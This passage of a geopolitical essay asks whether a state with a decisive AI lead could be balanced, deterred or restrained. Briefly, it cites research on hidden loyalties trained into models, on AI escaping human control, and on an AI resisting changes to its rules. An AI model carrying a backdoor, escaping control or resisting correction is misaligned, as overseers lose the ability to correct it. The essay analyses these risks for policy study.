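| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would be a factor of 8 to 64 if AI capability doubles about every four months, or 3 to 11 if it doubles every seven. Both doubling times come from tests of how long a task AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. Amadori and colleagues cite the seven-month figure from the research group METR, for the years up to early 2025. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four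 months, on a stricter version of the same measure. But a model that can finish eight-hour programming tasks is not eight times as good at finding submarines as one that can finish one-hour tasks, and may be no better at all.

If the leader and a rival twelve months behind both keep doubling their capability every four months, the rival will still have an eighth of the leader's capability in ten years. The leader's relative lead grows as Amadori and colleagues describe only if the leader speeds up and the rival does not. If the leader began doubling every two months while the rival still took four, the leader would go from 8 times the rival's capability to 64 times within a year.

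*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. A technology that spread through whole economies, as electricity did, might not favour the country that invented it.

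Ideas also take time to become weapons, as the American political scientist James Fearon stresses in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. An AI might design a drone swarm, but somebody still has to build the factories, train the units and settle the quarrels between departments. If the leader needs five years to put a new weapon into service and a rival needs three, a rival whose AI is a year behind would still have the weapon a year before the leader. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would run the factories too. That would shorten the delay, though the robots would also have to be built.

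The leader's advantage in computing power is easier to measure than its advantage in capability. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Yet in 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models and Chinese ones 15, a ratio of less than three to one. A count of models is a poor measure of their quality, but it suggests that a country can do a good deal with fewer chips.

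Segal also points out that the American lead belongs mostly to private companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as the company's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. The US government therefore doesn't fully control the lead that its rivals fear.

A state that races to catch up in AI could lose control of its own system, which was not a risk in earlier arms races. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count this among three risks of racing, along with being overtaken and provoking a war. Competitors have less time to make sure their systems do what people want, and the least careful may finish first. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI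 that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043. If the winning system escaped human control, no state would hold the decisive advantage, and it would no longer matter whether the state that built it was benign.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Economic growth could also take a leader beyond the reach of any coalition. Suppose a state has a quarter of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, and AI makes its economy grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The rest begins with three times the leader's output, and the leader gains on it by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The leader's output passes everyone else's combined when 1.26 multiplied by itself t times equals 3, so

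t = ln 3 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 4.7 years.

If output were a fair measure of military strength, the leader would hold between a third and 45 per cent of the total for only about two of those years. Fiammenghi expects others to oppose it most strongly in that range. But small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot.

| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth | Others' growth | Years to pass the rest combined |
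|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 4.7 |
| 15% | 30% | 3% | 7.5 |
| 25% | 30% | 15% | 9.0 |
| 25% | 15% | 3% | 10.0 |
| 25% | 30% | 3% for three years, then 30% | Never; its share stays at 40% |

The second row is close to the American share adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. In the last row, the rest of the world adopts the same technology after three years.

No large economy has ever grown by 30 per cent a year. The American economy grew by about 19 per cent in 1942, during mobilisation for the Second World War, and China averaged roughly 10 per cent during its three fastest decades. People who expect much faster growth argue that AI would supply its own workers. More than half of those who answered the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technical progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall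 and colleagues report this result and the sceptics' reply that procurement and production would slow everything down.

Other countries would also be unlikely to keep growing at only 3 per cent. A country whose economy grew tenfold in nine years would need huge amounts of copper, machinery and energy, and would buy much of this abroad. It could hold others down to 3 per cent only by denying them the technology and accepting less trade. A benign state would find that hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal to share the benefits of AI.

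### Allies and middle powers

A weaker state can also try to combine with others. This fails if the coalition is too weak even when everyone joins, if it forms too late, or if its most likely members would rather join the leader. By Segal's figures, all countries other than the United States and China had about 10 per cent of the chip-cluster performance in 2025, and a coalition of China and those countries would have had a third of the American total.

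These countries have some leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. By withholding these products, they could hurt a leader that still depended on them. Segal writes that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to excel in some part of the industry, or to gain more from using AI than others gain from inventing it. He wonders whether this is realistic. If advanced models need huge sums and can then improve themselves, these countries may never catch up.

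How quickly a coalition forms may matter as much as how strong it is. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company or country becomes a hegemon if it reaches the point where its power sustains itself before others can recognise the threat, coordinate and respond. Napoleon, Hitler and imperial Japan all won at first by moving faster than their enemies could combine, and lost once they slowed down. The coalition that defeated Napoleon came together more than eight years after he crowned himself. With capability doubling every four months, it would double three times while a coalition took even a year to form. The post therefore considers a hegemon much less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years.

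Many middle powers may still side with the leader. In this strategy, which some writers call the "Vassal's Wager", a middle power backs the superpower it expects to win and hopes that the winner will respect its independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, an 80 per cent chance of doing so without a ruinous war, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI, and a 70 per cent chance of treating its ally well afterwards. The chance that the wager succeeds is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 27 per cent. A small country may still have no better option. But the patron needs the ally's help most while it has a rival, so by helping it win, the ally gives up much of its bargaining power.

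### Stealing the lead

A rival that can't match the leader's research can try to steal the results. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a spy who copied it would in a day wipe out the rival's lag of a year or more. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep out a great power's intelligence services for as long as the lead lasted. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

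A state that stole the leader's AI model would still need chips to run it. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many copies, so theft would narrow the gap without closing it. It would also have to steal again whenever the leader improved its model. If AI research became mostly automated, the leader might make more progress between thefts than the thief could copy, and its AI might be better at catching spies. Theft now seems one of the likelier ways for a lead to shrink, but it would probably be among the first to fail if the leader had a superintelligence it could control.

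### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons let a weak state protect itself without keeping up with stronger ones. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where size usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher. On this view, even a leader that outgrew the rest of the world combined could not safely invade a nuclear power.

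To change that, the leader would need either a strike that disarmed its enemy or an almost perfect defence. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* explains that a disarming strike would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines before the enemy could retaliate. For a decisive strategic advantage, the attacker would have to disable every other country's arsenal at the same time.

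*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic of deterrence into a formula. Let V be what a government would gain from a successful disarming strike, π the probability of success, D the damage it would suffer from retaliation if the strike failed, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking pays if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so the smallest prize that would tempt the government is

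V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a government with an even chance of success would strike only for a prize worth more than 1,020. If the chance of success rises to 90 per cent, the threshold falls to about 122, and at 99 per cent it falls to about 20. A lead in AI could therefore undermine deterrence well before a strike was certain to work.

A strike on a nuclear arsenal succeeds only if no serious retaliation follows, which is much harder than hitting most of the targets. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30, enough to destroy the largest American cities.

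Fearon argues that no attacker could be confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons. It would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at the same moment, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. If the attack had 100 independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37 per cent. If the attacker had enough weapons to try every step twice, each step would fail only once in 10,000 times, and the whole plan would work 99 per cent of the time. But a second missile doesn't help if the submarine is somewhere else. Planning errors like this defeat both attempts, and only a real test would reveal them.

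The strongest argument against Fearon concerns how much hardware the leader could build. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build sensors and interceptors in numbers nobody can afford now, while a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also raises the concern that AI could make warheads and submarines much easier to find.

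Countermeasures are usually cheaper than the systems they defeat. Fearon mentions decoys, random changes of course, and cutting command systems off from outside networks. A country that feared for its submarines could move them into a large inland lake. A country could also get around a missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. Such steps might restore deterrence, but Fearon admits that a world of hidden bombs would be more dangerous for everyone.

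Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, are closer to Fearon's view. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, they examine whether AI could locate every nuclear weapon, disable command networks or perfect missile defence. They think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, which they call a key check on the power of technologically advanced states. The research institute LawAI is unsure. It grants that Aschenbrenner may be right that sensors and billions of tiny drones could disable an arsenal, and says that a state that did this could dictate terms to the world. Sensors would have particular difficulty under water, because seawater blocks radio waves and light within a short distance.

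Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an argument. Fearon compares some claims about superintelligence to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If one may assume that AI can do anything physics allows, including control enemy generals' minds, no defence is adequate and no argument could show otherwise. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable. They are right that a disarming strike remains possible, but Fearon's argument is about what is likely, and the evidence so far supports him, at least when the target is a large nuclear power whose AI is a year or two behind. His argument is weaker for a power that stops improving its forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a deterrent protects such a state only for a time.

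Nuclear deterrence also leaves out most states, since 184 of the 193 members of the United Nations have no nuclear weapons, and many of those that feel safe rely on a promise of protection from the United States. Fearon accepts that AI could help its first users to take territory from non-nuclear opponents, as drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Vietnam or Brazil could therefore find an AI leader impossible to balance even if China could still deter it. Islands such as Vesk would gain little from China's missiles unless China was willing to risk its own cities to defend them.

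### Sabotage and preventive war

A rival that expects its deterrent to fail may attack before that happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based a strategy on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. This threat would deter states from trying.

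Rivals can block a bid for a decisive AI lead only if they notice it, are able to stop it, and are willing to risk retaliation. Large data centres are visible from space, and Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would be impossible to hide. But rivals could not see a better algorithm or the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves. The leader could also spread its computers over many sites, bury them, or finish before anyone decided to act.

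In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering rivals something in return for restraint. A benign leader has good reason to protect its data centres and laboratories from saboteurs. But if it succeeds, it also removes one of the few remaining ways to stop a government that is not benign.

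War over a coming AI lead can be rational even if both sides would prefer a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 argument about promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The rival has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 30 to it. In two years, the leader's AI will cut that chance to 5 per cent. War will then be worth −5 to the rival, and the leader will be able to take everything without a fight. Both would do better than in a war today if the leader agreed to leave the rival 35 for good, but if nothing can hold the leader to the agreement, the rival does better by attacking now.

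Nuclear weapons change this calculation by raising the losses from war. If the rival would lose 80 in a war, attacking now is worth −40 to it, and it will wait even if it expects to be defenceless later. Katzke and Futerman therefore worry about limited attacks, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a chip factory, that a desperate government might hope to keep small. They think Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Their argument to people who want the United States to race is that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify racing, it would also be powerful enough to justify attacking whoever was about to win.

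Rendall and colleagues doubt that the prospect of a decisive AI lead will cause a preventive war soon. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, because the United States and China both depend on its chips and China claims the island.

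### What governments appear to believe

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than what it can do, because a first-strike capability that doesn't exist can still start a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* begins with the question of whether China expects a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If Beijing expects only to be poorer than it otherwise would have been, sabotaging the American project is not worth the risk.

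Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. Openness would ease the fear Kreps describes, but a state that thought it was about to win would have little reason to be open.

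Neither superpower has consistently behaved as if a decisive advantage were close. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government that believed a lead of a few months would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that would help it catch up. President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, but he may mean money and prestige.

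Disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also gives other countries little reason to begin the countermeasures that Fearon counts on, and new submarines take years to build. Meanwhile, China has been enlarging its nuclear arsenal for reasons that seem to have little to do with AI. Those warheads may do more to balance an American lead than anything China has built in response to it.

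## What could restrain a benign state that no one can balance

A well-meaning state with a decisive lead in AI might bind itself with promises or build limits into the technology, even if nobody outside could stop it. Its own soldiers, officials and courts might also refuse to go along with an abuse.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the promises and technical limits that the United States could use to convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to destroy them as states. The aim is to avoid a preventive war, which a frightened rival might start before the United States gains its lead. Measures that would reassure a rival may not be enough to restrain the leading state.

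### Why promises are hard to believe

A leading state's promise of restraint has to hold even after the state has become far stronger than it was when it made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. How a government behaves while others can resist it is weak evidence of how it will behave when they cannot. Fixed penalties also shrink relative to a growing economy. A fine of $300 billion is about 1 per cent of American national income today, but it would be only 0.1 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

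The type shift problem is that a government's wishes can change. In game theory, a player's "type" is a characteristic that the other players cannot see, in this case how much the government would like to use a decisive lead against its rivals. The standard models assume that a player's type never changes. But elections replace real governments, and officials may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Fénelon worried about a good prince's successors, but the prince himself could also become more aggressive.

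Words alone are weak evidence that a state is benign, because a hostile government would say the same things. A costly signal is an action that makes a promise more believable because the state gives something up by taking it, or would lose something by breaking the promise.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness when the lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Voters may not object, and allies may be unable to punish it |
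| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | A hostile state would pay too, to avoid an early war |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | A hostile state would keep paying until it was ready |
| Reducible cost | Now, but good behaviour earns some of it back | Assets that a third party holds | An attack may be worth more than the assets |

Patell and Guest work out how large the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would need to be. In their model, a rival can start a war now, which would harm both sides, or wait until the leader has its advantage. An aggressive leader would then gain V by using the advantage but lose m, the penalty. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Suppose V is 100 and the leader would lose 20 in an early war. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive leader will promise restraint, avoid the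 war, break the promise and gain 70 overall. A penalty of 100 would stop it from breaking the promise.

When the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, aggressive and restrained governments both make the promise and keep it. The rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to. Structural realists likewise value a balance of power because it protects other states whatever the leader's character.

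It is hard to see who could impose such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Other governments punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that no one can balance might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think the state would still lose something, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been rich and admired. That loss matters most to a government that is already benign.

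### Removing the option of attack

A leader could use what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which make an attack impossible instead of giving the leader more to lose by attacking. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design weapons that could disarm a rival, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for an attack, whoever gives the order.

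Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Even if the leader managed it, a rival would need proof that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries that human engineers turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. To prevent that, the leader would have to build a rule into every later generation that nobody could remove, which would be dangerous if the rule were badly chosen.

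Special hardware might help with the proof. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could show other governments how much computing went into training a model without revealing the model. It could also disable the chip if the owner broke an agreed rule. A group of states might jointly control the rules, so that a very large training run would need approval from several governments. A leading state could also let another state run the leader's models on sealed chips that the other state controlled, and give up the power to withdraw the models.

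These arrangements would restore an outside check without a rival army. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but the cases would have to withstand tampering by governments, and early versions might be less secure. The leader would also have to accept the system before it could make enough unsealed chips of its own. Like the victor of a great war, it has less reason to bind itself the longer it expects its lead to last.

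Patell and Guest discuss some more speculative devices:

- **Escrow.** The leader houses many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. If it attacks anyone, the host seizes or destroys them. To avoid that loss, the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors, the owner by faking an attack and the enemy by hiding one. A weapon that simply will not work outside its own country's borders is harder to fool.
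- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by the leader would trigger the locking or destruction of some of its own key assets, such as military data centres.

Automatic punishment has a precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the states that designed the punishment. A dominant state could stop anyone from building a device to punish it, so it would have to agree to one, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to do so today.

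### What would be feasible, and for whom

Patell and Guest think the United States would find it very difficult to make a believable promise of restraint if its adversaries were sure that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them, though a great deal of political effort and several technical breakthroughs might make such a promise possible. They are more hopeful about what they regard as the realistic case, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. Modest measures might then be enough to prevent a war.

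Suppose a rival would lose 20 by starting a war now and 100 if the leader later destroyed it. It will attack if it thinks the chance of destruction is above 20 per cent. If it is certain that the leader will gain its lead, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of misuse is below 20 per cent. If it thinks the chance of a lead is only 30 per cent, it will wait as long as it thinks the chance of misuse is below two-thirds.

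This is a good argument that reassurance could prevent a war, but it does not show that anything would restrain the leading state afterwards. Once the lead is real, the rival no longer doubts that it will come, but has also lost the chance to act on its fear. A hostile government would benefit from the same reassurances, since they would keep its rivals from acting before it had secured its lead.

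The strategy also gives the least reassurance to the weakest countries. The United States has a selfish reason to reassure China, because China could attack its data centres. Norland would have no such reason to reassure Vesk, which could not attack anyone. And a promise not to destroy a state would not rule out closing its ports or choosing its government.

Some of Patell and Guest's nearer-term proposals would strengthen domestic checks. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their systems should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict partly as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an attack by autonomous systems might involve no service members and last only an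 hour. Patell and Guest also suggest narrowing the exception that lets presidents notify only eight congressional leaders of some covert operations.

### When a government no longer needs people to obey

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When soldiers and nationalist politicians seized Berlin in March 1920, many civil servants refused to work for them, workers went on strike, and the new government collapsed within days. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow failed.

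*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how AI could weaken this check. A government whose soldiers and police come from the population cannot treat that population too badly, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would have no such ties to the population, and AI surveillance could let a government predict unrest and stop it before it spreads.

If an illegal order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and only ten people are needed, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. One refusal does not always stop a plot, and people often copy one another, so the real difference may be smaller. But needing many accomplices also makes a plot harder to hide.

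*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass into military systems built with its help. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup and attack computer networks. The paper's suggested remedies include building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, having independent auditors check for hidden loyalties, and giving several bodies access to the strongest systems.

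AI poses a serious problem for the substitution thesis, which holds that domestic institutions can restrain a state as well as a rival would. Vesk has no fleet, so it relies on Norland's parliament and officers to restrain Norland. If AI lets Norland's prime minister ignore them, Vesk loses its protection even though Norland's constitution looks the same from outside.

Some people make the stronger claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it, even if it obeyed its controllers perfectly. Suppose the director of Norland's AI programme refuses to hand the AI over to parliament. The prime minister sends the army, and the AI defeats it. After that, elections continue only because the director allows them.

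Those who make this claim see two possible safeguards. Progress might be slow and control widely shared, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the AI itself might protect democracy and refuse orders to undermine it. But if the AI resisted every change to this rule, engineers could not fix mistakes in it. The AI might also stop people from replacing their constitution with a better one.

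The claim holds only if one person can command the AI alone and the AI can defeat an army. Defeating an army would take weapons and machines, many of which people would have to build and hand over. Until then, parliament could cut off the AI's electricity. The argument is a strong reason to settle who may give such a system orders before it reaches that point, but it does not show that democracies will fail to do so.

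*Bounding Superpowers* (2024), by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, applies Deudney's theory to this problem and treats the control of superintelligence as a matter for republican constitutionalism. For AI, mutual restraint could mean that no office may train, alter or command the strongest systems without the consent of the executive, the legislature and a court.

Such a division can leave the leader unchecked, as it does with American nuclear weapons. The weapons carry locks that keep an officer from using them without authorisation, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A lock on AI that stopped only subordinates would give other countries little reassurance. Like other domestic checks, a division of power inside Norland would do little to protect the islanders unless Vesk or some common institution also had a veto.

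Overseers must also understand what they oversee. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. A parliament would face a similar mismatch if it questioned a ministry whose AI was far better than its own. Davidson, in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, warned that democratic institutions may struggle to keep up with innovation at machine speed, though he also thinks AI could strengthen democracy. A legislature with its own AI auditors might examine a ministry better than any committee does now, so equal access to AI may improve oversight more than slowing its use in government would.

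### The case for a lead held by democracies

Amodei knows that a democracy could misuse AI, but he thinks the alternative is worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says democracies should be able to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He urges caution about fully autonomous weapons and AI in strategic decisions but doesn't rule them out, because he thinks both have legitimate uses in defending democracies.

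Corr argues more bluntly in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* that democracies must get ahead quickly if there is even a small chance that AI is as powerful as some expect. But if AI is that powerful, a democratic government might abuse it, so the case for getting ahead depends on how that risk compares with the risk of falling behind.

Suppose an autocracy would abuse a decisive lead with 80 per cent probability and a democracy with 20 per cent. If one side is certain to gain such a lead and each is equally likely to, the chance of abuse is 50 per cent. If a democratic push raises the democracies' chance of leading to 80 per cent, the chance of abuse falls to 32 per cent, which is a strong reason to push. But suppose that without a race there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody gains a decisive lead, and the remaining 20 per cent is split evenly between the two sides. The chance of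 abuse is then only 10 per cent. Amodei's case is much stronger if a decisive lead for somebody is unavoidable. He must also account for the harm a race may do to the countries that take part, since Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among its dangers.

Someone also has to enforce Amodei's limits. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic acted as a domestic check, much as an officer does when he refuses an order. But the Pentagon had also signed AI contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic's refusal alone could not have stopped it from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons if the other companies were willing. Clear laws would be a firmer limit, if the government obeyed them.

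*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a pluralist argument against centralising AI to win the race with China. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of the technology but not at centralisation, because concentrating power does an authoritarian government no harm at home. This is a good reason not to put every American AI project under one office, but it does not settle what to do about the most dangerous abilities. The essay accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to make a pathogen.

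### Whether one strong authority is safer than many

The best argument for concentrated power is that many people may become able to make dangerous weapons. Suppose advanced AI lets small groups build weapons that can kill millions and are much cheaper than any defence. If each group has a 0.1 per cent chance of using them each year, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1 per cent with ten groups and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Threats of retaliation work poorly against terrorists or people who lose control of their own systems. Someone therefore has to stop the weapons from spreading early, which requires being stronger than everyone they police. This may become harder each year as training AI becomes cheaper.

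Supporters of this view add that life under such an authority might be good. If AI makes goods and labour abundant, a ruler who cares even slightly about other people could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Past tyrants were often afraid of rivals, greedy for scarce resources and surrounded by flatterers. Some argue that a ruler with secure power, plenty for everybody and an honest AI adviser might become kinder over time.

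The first step makes a persuasive case that few states should hold the weapons, but not that only one should. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while pointing thousands of them at each other. President Kennedy had feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but even now there are only nine. Hendrycks and colleagues would likewise keep AI weapons from rogue groups while rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance. If each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing the weapons, going from a thousand holders to two removes nearly all the risk of misuse, and going from two to one removes very little more. But two great powers might fight each other, so the comparison between one holder and two also depends on the danger of war.

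AI may be harder to contain than uranium, because a thief can copy a model but not a reactor. That would justify stronger controls on chips, data centres and the most dangerous models, but it would not by itself justify letting one government decide everything else.

A leading state once offered to give up a monopoly on a weapon like this. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed. Each side asked the other to trust it during the transition, the same difficulty Patell and Guest describe. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union before the first Soviet test in 1949. That is some evidence for restraint,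 but the American lead was not decisive, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe.

The claim that secure power makes rulers kinder resembles Dante's belief that a monarch with nothing left to want would be just. Its supporters point out that no ruler has ever been completely secure, so past tyrannies prove little against the claim, but this also means that history offers no direct evidence for it. One reason to doubt the claim is that the people who win a struggle for total power may be unusually ruthless. Another is that a ruler can ask an honest adviser to stop criticising him. If the claim were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake. Even if it were right, everyone would live well only with the ruler's permission, which republicans such as Pettit regard as domination.

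### Checks on frontier AI in the United States

American checks on the strongest AI systems were still weak in late 2026. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

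On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The president can fire Clayton, so appointing him does not protect other countries from a president who wants to misuse AI.

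These measures mostly concern whether companies build and run their systems safely. That matters to other countries too, because a superintelligence that escaped its government's control might rule in its place, as Rendall and colleagues warn. But the accord and the state laws are aimed at developers, and a safe and obedient system would do whatever the government ordered.

Most limits on the government itself are older and more general, such as elections, courts and the war powers of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a signal of restraint, but they note that it may not cover weapons designed with AI. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.
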